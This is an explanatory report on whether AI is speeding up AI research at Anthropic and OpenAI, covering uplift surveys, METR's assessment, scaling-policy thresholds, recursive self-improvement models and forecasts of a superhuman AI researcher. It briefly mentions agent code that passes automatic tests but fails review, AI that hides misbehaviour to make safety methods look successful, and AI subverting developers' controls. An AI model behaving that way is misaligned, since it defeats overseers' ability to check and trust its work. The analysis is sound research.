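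Inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown, but the quality of the AI's code may explain more. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who saw such code could easily have felt that the work was going fast, then spent a long time repairing it.

The trial tested AI from early 2025, so it is no longer good evidence of how useful AI is now. METR also can't easily repeat it. According to Kwa, developers' strong preference for working with AI ruled out a new randomised trial. Such a trial requires some people to work without AI, and those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most.

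In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The figures differ because people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial measured a slowdown at around that time, though with different people, so the respondents may remember AI as more helpful than it was.

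The speedups that Anthropic staff report from AI have risen steeply. An earlier system card, the document that accompanies a new model, gave a median uplift of 2x among heavy users, according to wunan, a LessWrong contributor who suspected the figure was inflated. By March 2026 the median in a staff survey was 4x, which Redwood Research considered very unlikely to be the true labour uplift. In October the average was about 12x. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this last figure came from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster Anthropic's best internal model made them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

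METR has been just as wary of staff surveys that suggest AI cannot automate research. In February 2026, Anthropic cited one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The 2025 trial doesn't justify dismissing the twelvefold figure altogether. The developers believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were actually working at about 0.8 times, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. The same error would reduce twelve to eight, which is still a very large speedup. But the error could well be larger now. Someone who has run ten experiments in a day may overestimate the speedup by comparing that day with the time all ten would have taken by hand, when without AI they would have run at most the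 best two.

### Estimating uplift from code

Code leaves a record, so it provides a check that does not depend on memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this into labour uplift with a standard formula from economics:

*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that β is one half, roughly the median of what people suggest when asked. The square root of eight gives an uplift of 2.8.

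The formula assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. In reality, they might spend less, because they have plenty of code and need to think about what to do with it, or more, because coding has become so productive. Kwa shows that the answer hardly changes:

| How coding relates to other research work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
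|---|---|---|---|
| More code is of little use without more of the other work | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between, as the simple formula assumes | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.83 |
| Code can largely replace the other work | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first case, coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times the code in so little time, and researchers gain many hours for other work. In the last case, they gain less per hour but spend more hours on the work that AI speeds up. These two effects nearly cancel when code output increases eightfold, but they would not if the increase were much larger or smaller.

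More seriously, eight times as much code may not be eight times as valuable. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is equally padded, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which lowers the uplift to about two. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between the tasks in a project.

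Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone, but notes that others at METR disagree. Help with other work would raise the figure. By the earlier arithmetic, an uplift of 2.5 makes software research about 1.7 times as fast as before, and progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Code output could therefore rise eightfold while progress speeds up too little for an outsider to notice easily.

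### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has tried to measure whether its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, described the agents' growing role. A November follow-up with the same main title added new figures, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

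These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for serving models to users. OpenAI pointed out in September that a failure at any step can hold up the whole research process. As AI takes over the easier steps, the steps that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast research moves.

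The percentages also cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of those tasks changed between March and October. The improvement would look too large if researchers had learned to avoid delegating tasks the agents would fail, or too small if they had grown confident enough to hand over harder ones.

OpenAI's most revealing figure comes from a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the output of the people who remain by about 1.7. The answers are hypothetical, and respondents may have understated the agents' value because they were reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, 1.7 is far below twelve and close to the gains in value that METR's respondents reported. An Automated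 Coder would have to be worth more to a company than *all* its software engineers, and this survey suggests that OpenAI's agents were far from that in autumn 2026.

Agent activity has grown much faster than this. By November, agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from about $600 in August. But an agent can run all day without producing anything of value, and researchers told OpenAI that they still found agents' research judgement poor. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, AI has begun to contribute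 to the part of research that distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The share, weighted by the time people spend on each kind of work, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Some of the ratings used to calculate it come from Claude itself.

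### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR studied that directly between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when Anthropic gave METR's staff access to a great deal of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

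In November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

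Unreleased models affect this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old rate. The newer internal models, which METR dated by when most employees could use them, make a lasting change of pace more likely. Someone who follows only public releases would therefore notice the change later than the company does.

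The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make its own acceleration look larger than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Which explanation is right matters because a pace of 1.4 would mean about 17 months of progress at the old rate in a year, while 1.9 would mean almost 23.

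All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and models do worse on messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of questions that its best models can't answer. So the AECI could have accelerated even if models' ability to choose good research directions improved no faster than before.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

An index can rise faster for reasons other than AI's help, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. METR considered several such causes. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

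Anthropic's staff also disagreed about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip many experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's 80% leaves out experiments. If AI helps researchers write more experiments, the company has good reason to buy more computers to run them, and those computers also speed up progress. Counting the added computers separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. This roughly follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and experiment compute grow in proportion. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

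Much of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution, since Anthropic might never have bought the extra computers if AI had not made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for predicting whether the acceleration will last and for deciding how to limit it. Companies can copy an AI quickly, but they need chips, buildings and electricity to add computers. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting compute for research would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

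Extra compute would also help reconcile the conflicting estimates. By the earlier calculation, doubling the pace of progress requires a labour uplift of about nine, but Kwa found an uplift of only about 2.5 from coding in the second quarter of 2026. If experiment compute has risen above its old trend by the same factor as labour, an uplift of only 3.3 would be enough. Alternatively, uplift may have grown sharply between spring and autumn, as the Slack polls suggest, or the AECI may exaggerate the acceleration. Cotra notes that the staff's figure of twelve agrees well with the calculated figure of ten, but both are too rough for the agreement to be strong evidence.

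Even the two published estimates of AI's share of the increase give quite different results. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 44% of the increase, that figure would be only about 1.2.

METR based its conclusion partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

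METR's judgement still has value despite the redactions. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also publicly criticised the redactions, while noting that it could lose future access for such criticism. But even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the hidden data were unsure how to interpret it, so the data can't have been decisive.

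*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This doesn't prove that none exists. The hidden evidence matters most for this finding, which outsiders can't check. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI mostly speeds up the work of people who still decide what to do.

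### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic had already committed to watching for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle growing risks. The policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. By Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

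In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

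In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic said in its early November filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

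Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The wording gives that view considerable support, because it requires only that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that AI be a *plausible* cause. Neither the uncertainty around 1.9 nor the guesswork behind 80% is enough to rule out her view.

Anthropic could reply that the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. It could also object that METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may have been higher. And if Tadepalli is right, compute for experiments, one of the "other inputs," has grown too. At most, these points could justify uncertainty about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

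The delay is as troubling for outsiders as the ambiguity. The public learned in November what Anthropic had privately considered plausible in August. In METR's latest tests, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by more than half over a delay that long. A threshold meant as an early warning is much less useful if the people it should warn don't hear about it until the next model is out.

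### Indicators that would settle more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators to track how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. The paper predates METR's assessment, but several of its proposals address questions that METR left open.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Companies | Whether coding still limits research, and so how to convert code into labour uplift |
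| Trials comparing people with and without AI | Companies | Whether staff are really as much faster as they feel |
| Number of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | How much of a faster pace comes from hiring |
| How companies divide their compute | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | How much comes from running more experiments |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people | Companies | Whether computers are replacing researchers |
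| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies | Whether people still choose the direction of research |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Companies | How many of AI's errors people miss |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its developers' controls | Companies | Whether people can trust the research that AI does |

Headcount, compute and spending are the easiest to track because companies already need these numbers to run their business. Trials and reviews of past oversight take the most work. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

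Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider some of this information commercially sensitive. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Such a system could have given officials much of what Anthropic redacted without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors. Officials also would not have had to rely on one company's willingness to invite inspectors in.

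They also want companies to measure how much AI speeds up safety research separately from how much it speeds up capabilities research. Safety research may benefit less because safety is harder to measure, since an AI that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful. OpenAI's success rates and METR's estimate for Anthropic do not separate the two. If capabilities research speeds up more, researchers will have less time to make each new model safe than they had for the last one, even if AI helps them work much faster.

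## Turning a research speed-up into a date

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that alone is not enough to predict when AI research will be automated. The speed-up could fade as researchers run out of easy ideas, hold steady, or grow as better AI speeds up research further. Which of these happens affects how much time is left far more than whether today's pace is 1.7 or 2 times the old one.

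### The feedback loop

The loop begins when a company gives a better model to its own researchers. They test more ideas, find better algorithms sooner and train a still better model, which speeds them up again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways one advance helps with the next. An advance can make AI more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, or more capable, so that fewer tasks require a person.

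Each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Fields as different as farming and semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Progress accelerates only if AI increases research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

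Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this race as a condition. Suppose that a company hires nobody and adds no chips. Its algorithms then improve at an accelerating rate if

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

- *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A company's algorithmic efficiency doubles when it can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and compute for experiments.
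- *u* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

If *r* is 1.5, each 10% gain in efficiency makes further gains harder, so research effort has to grow by 6.7% to keep the pace steady. Progress speeds up if the better AI adds 10% to research effort, but slows down if it adds only 5%.

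The condition becomes simpler once AI does all the research. On a fixed number of chips, AI that is 10% more efficient can do about 10% more research work, so progress accelerates if *r* is above one, provided that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold it back. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

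### How strong the loop is now

People still do some of the research, so the strength of the loop currently depends on how much each improvement in AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop could sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

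GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, that gain makes research about four times as productive. At 15% per point, it makes research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger, and they did not rule out that it would soon be strong enough.

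A loop that can't sustain itself can still bring a date forward, because companies also hire people and buy chips. In the same model, if *r* × *u* × *c* is a constant *p* below one, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of that outside growth by 1/(1 − *p*). Nine is 60% of fifteen, so *p* is about 0.6, and algorithms should end up improving about 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. By Ajeya Cotra's estimate, explained below, that is roughly enough to double the overall pace. METR's finding at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

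A much weaker loop is harder to reconcile with METR's finding. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) draws on the same model and argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts *p* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would eventually make algorithms improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its finding, and saw no signs of acceleration. If METR is right that progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025, and that AI is now the main cause, then either the loop is stronger than Naam thought or AI has produced a temporary speed-up.

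### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra reaches the labour uplift behind a doubled pace, first four to nine and later about ten, in three steps.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra speed. Let *P* be the new pace as a multiple of the old one, and *s* the share of progress that algorithms provided at the old pace. Algorithms must then improve

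*k* = 1 + (*P* − 1)/*s*

times as fast as before. To double the overall pace, *k* must be 3 if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

To get from algorithmic progress to labour uplift, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute also stays on its previous trend, labour uplift must be *k*², which is between 4 and 9.

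The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Suppose a company used to double its research staff every year, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At twice the pace, a year's worth of added difficulty arrives in six months, but the staff grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in that time. AI has to make up the rest, so its uplift must also grow by a factor of about 1.4 every six months to hold the new pace. For example, an uplift of seven would have to grow in six months to ten, Cotra's rough figure for today.

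Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure, because it squares *k*. If AI caused all of the speed-up and algorithms used to provide half of all progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives an uplift of about 2.6 to 25 before accounting for diminishing returns. Kwa's estimate from code output is close to the low end of that range, and the Slack polls' estimate of 12 is well inside it, so the method can't show which of the two is right.

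It does show that a doubled pace will not last by itself. If AI stopped improving tomorrow and researchers kept their current uplift, the pace would gradually fall back towards the old one as ideas got harder to find.

### What the speed-up does to a date

Suppose that a threshold lies two years away at the old pace. If the speed-up vanishes at once, reaching the threshold takes 24 months. If the pace stays at double, it takes 12. If the pace starts at double and itself doubles every six months, it takes about 7.5. The last figure comes from the formula

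time left = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0.69 × *L* / (*p* × *d*))

where *L* is the distance to the threshold in months at the old pace, *p* is now the present pace as a multiple of the old one, and *d* is the number of months in which the pace doubles.

| Pace from now on | Threshold two years away at the old pace | Threshold ten years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace at once | 24 months | 120 months |
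| Stays at double | 12 months | 60 months |
| Starts at double, then doubles every 12 months | 9 months | 26 months |
| Starts at double, then doubles every 6 months | 7.5 months | 18 months |

The distance to the threshold matters much less when the pace of research compounds. A threshold five times as far away takes five times as long to reach at a steady pace, but only 2.4 times as long if the pace doubles every six months. If one forecaster thinks automated research was two years away at the old pace and another thinks it was ten, their predicted dates would then differ by less than a year. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

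For the pace of progress to double every six months, uplift would have to rise very steeply. By Cotra's method, with algorithms providing half of all progress, doubling the old pace requires an uplift of 9 and quadrupling it requires 49. Diminishing returns would raise both figures. Anthropic staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March and an average of about 12 in October. If their uplift kept tripling every seven months, it would take about 11 months to go from 9 to 49, which would double the pace. The two polls used different methods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests a doubling time closer to a year.

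Another check gives two different doubling times. Lifland and colleagues use estimates that AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. At that rate of growth, the pace doubles in about a year. But the part of the pace due to AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold. If that part grew by the same factor again by May 2027, the pace would reach about 3.5, double its November level. Two rough estimates aren't enough to show which quantity to extrapolate.

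### Six methods and their dates

Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings in November 2026 to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. They tried five simple methods and one full simulation, and assumed that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

| Method | What it does | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 | Any further speed-up from automation |
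| Labour uplift | Extends the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 | Further speed-up from automation, and errors in what staff report |
| Automation levels | Extends the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 | Further speed-up from automation |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing gain in research speed from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 | Direct evidence of how much AI helped a year ago |
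| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 | The chance that the loop stalls |
| Filtered full model | Keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Causes of the speed-up that the model does not contain |

The research-taste result is the most striking of the simple ones because it falls in 2027 even though it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating. The date shifts depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method also suits the milestone, since taste is what separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder. But it is not independent of the full model, because it is a simplified version of that model and its plausible parameter values are chosen using that model.

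The labour-uplift method may forecast too early a date, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues suspect that assuming a constant exponential makes the forecast too late, because uplift may grow faster as AI takes over more of the work.

The two dates for uplift per index point depend on different assumptions about the past year. The December date is based on the assumption that the uplift that staff reported over that time is accurate. The July date is based on the assumption that AI had not meaningfully automated any research twelve months earlier. In that case, the entire speed-up happened within the year, so the trend is steeper and the date is earlier.

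Davidson's toy model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain acceleration. Under that assumption, it predicts superintelligence in about a year, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to come before that. The model therefore can't be evidence for the assumption, which is the main point in dispute.

The filtered full model gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model's predecessors, including Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which divided AI research into many tasks and modelled how automating them would speed up progress. The current version of the AI Futures model runs many simulations with different assumptions. Less than three months before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive set, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress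 at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then discarded the simulations that did not match the new figure and took the date from the rest.

Filtering of this kind is reasonable if the model is sound and only its settings were unlikely. But when something happens that a model had given a very low probability, the model itself may be wrong, and the surviving simulations may fit the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulations that also showed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than that.

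In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026, which outsiders can partly check. Consistent with this, Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But OpenAI's researchers still found their agents' research judgement poor this autumn, so February 2027 deserves less weight than the later dates. Sarma and colleagues have called for independent experts to test influential takeoff models as thoroughly as they test climate models, and this episode is a good reason to do so.

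Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but they are far from independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on reports from Anthropic's staff, so an error about one company could shift most of them together. They also all have to predict compounding progress, which is difficult because, as Mowshowitz notes, small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

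### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

The most important argument that the loop will stall is that an AI researcher can have a thousand ideas in a day, but a company has a limited number of chips to test them on. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett, Whitfill and Wu, and Anson Ho on this bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that automating AI research would probably not accelerate AI progress by itself.

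How much the bottleneck matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, for example by choosing experiments better or running them on smaller models. Economists often describe this with the formula

speed of research = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where *L* is now labour and *E* is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's level, and the halves give them equal weight. The lower ρ is, the less one can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, the formula becomes Cotra's square-root rule. The table shows what happens if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

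| Labour, compared with today | Square-root rule | ρ = −0.2 | Labour can't replace compute at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 times | No faster |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | No faster |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | No faster |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | About 30 times | No faster |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports the ceiling of about 30 used in the middle case. A ceiling that high barely changes the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a tenfold increase in labour has nearly the same effect as under Cotra's rule. The ceiling would mainly slow the takeoff afterwards.

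If labour can't replace compute at all, the loop stops. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate from data whether it can, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline, compute and labour replace each other easily. In the alternative, researchers have to test ideas at nearly the size of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow, and labour can hardly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu stress that they had little data on research compute and wages.

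The main question is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend this. But some ideas work only at large scale, and researchers relying on small experiments would wrongly reject them. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without halting progress, which is also evidence against a hard limit from compute. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because each one takes more compute as models grow.

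METR's finding is some evidence against the extreme case. If AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, extra labour helps even when compute is limited. However, Tadepalli objects that Anthropic also added compute for experiments, which leaves room for doubt.

In any case, compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. For the next year or two, the software-only condition is therefore too strict a test of whether research will speed up. It matters more later, when a company wants to make progress faster than anyone can build chips and power stations.

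### Other ways the loop could slow down

Training takes time as well as compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a frontier training run can last three months or more. At most three such runs would fit one after another into the nine-month wait in the earlier example, so progress could not follow a smooth curve. Companies can partly get round this by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by finding algorithms that reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach will go.

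Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for such text. It should work for much of AI research, where an agent can try a change and measure the result, but less well in fields such as biology.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of research work instantly, people would still have to do the remaining tenth, so research could go at most ten times as fast as before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a single task that still needs a person, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress even when AI does almost everything else. Once AI learned that task, progress could suddenly become much faster, though the share of automated work would hardly change. Someone who had seen only the slow progress before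 then would wrongly conclude that the loop was weak.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that automating AI research takes less research judgement than people assume. Recent AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, without needing deep new theories. New theories are much of the point of mathematics, but an AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe produces a better model. On this view, systematic search can partly replace research judgement. The argument is weaker for ideas that can only be tested with a large training run.

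Even where search works well, its gains may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would surge until AI had used up these gains, then slow to the rate set by the parts of the work where AI helps less. METR's measurements, which cover one year at one company, can't distinguish such a surge from lasting acceleration.

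Physical experiments impose a firmer limit. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that searches for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing what to test, but each test takes just as long. If one agent goes straight to a productive hypothesis 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess, the better agent can be at most nine times as fast. An agent that always chose perfectly still took 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when tests ran at digital speed.

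AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker there. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive later. It gives a much better reason to expect a delay between automated AI research and new medicines, materials or chip factories, which all have to wait for physical tests.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

The formulas give precise answers, but most of their inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public data on many of these inputs.

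| Input | Public evidence | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for large models | Measured, but with uncertain data since 2024 |
| Growth in staff | Two- to threefold a year | Measured, but for all staff and not only researchers |
| Growth in computing chips | About 3.3-fold a year | Measured from outside |
| Compute that companies use to run AI researchers | None | Unknown outside the companies |
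| How easily labour replaces compute | One inconclusive study | Judged |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports and code output | Mostly judged |
| AI's share of the recent speed-up | METR's figure of about 80% | Judged |
| How fast the pace itself will grow | Two rough estimates six months apart | Judged |

Even the measured inputs don't settle whether the loop could sustain itself after full automation. Suppose research effort triples every year, in line with the growth of staff and chips. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, *r* is about 0.8 and progress fades. If it grows 3.5-fold, *r* is 1.1 and progress accelerates slightly. If it grows tenfold, *r* is 2.1 and progress accelerates very quickly. (Because growth compounds, *r* here is the logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of effort growth.) Published estimates of efficiency growth include all three figures.

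The usual estimates of *r* may also be too high. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help much more when a company trains larger models. Past growth in compute has therefore made new algorithms look better than they would have on a fixed number of chips, which is the situation the software-only condition describes.

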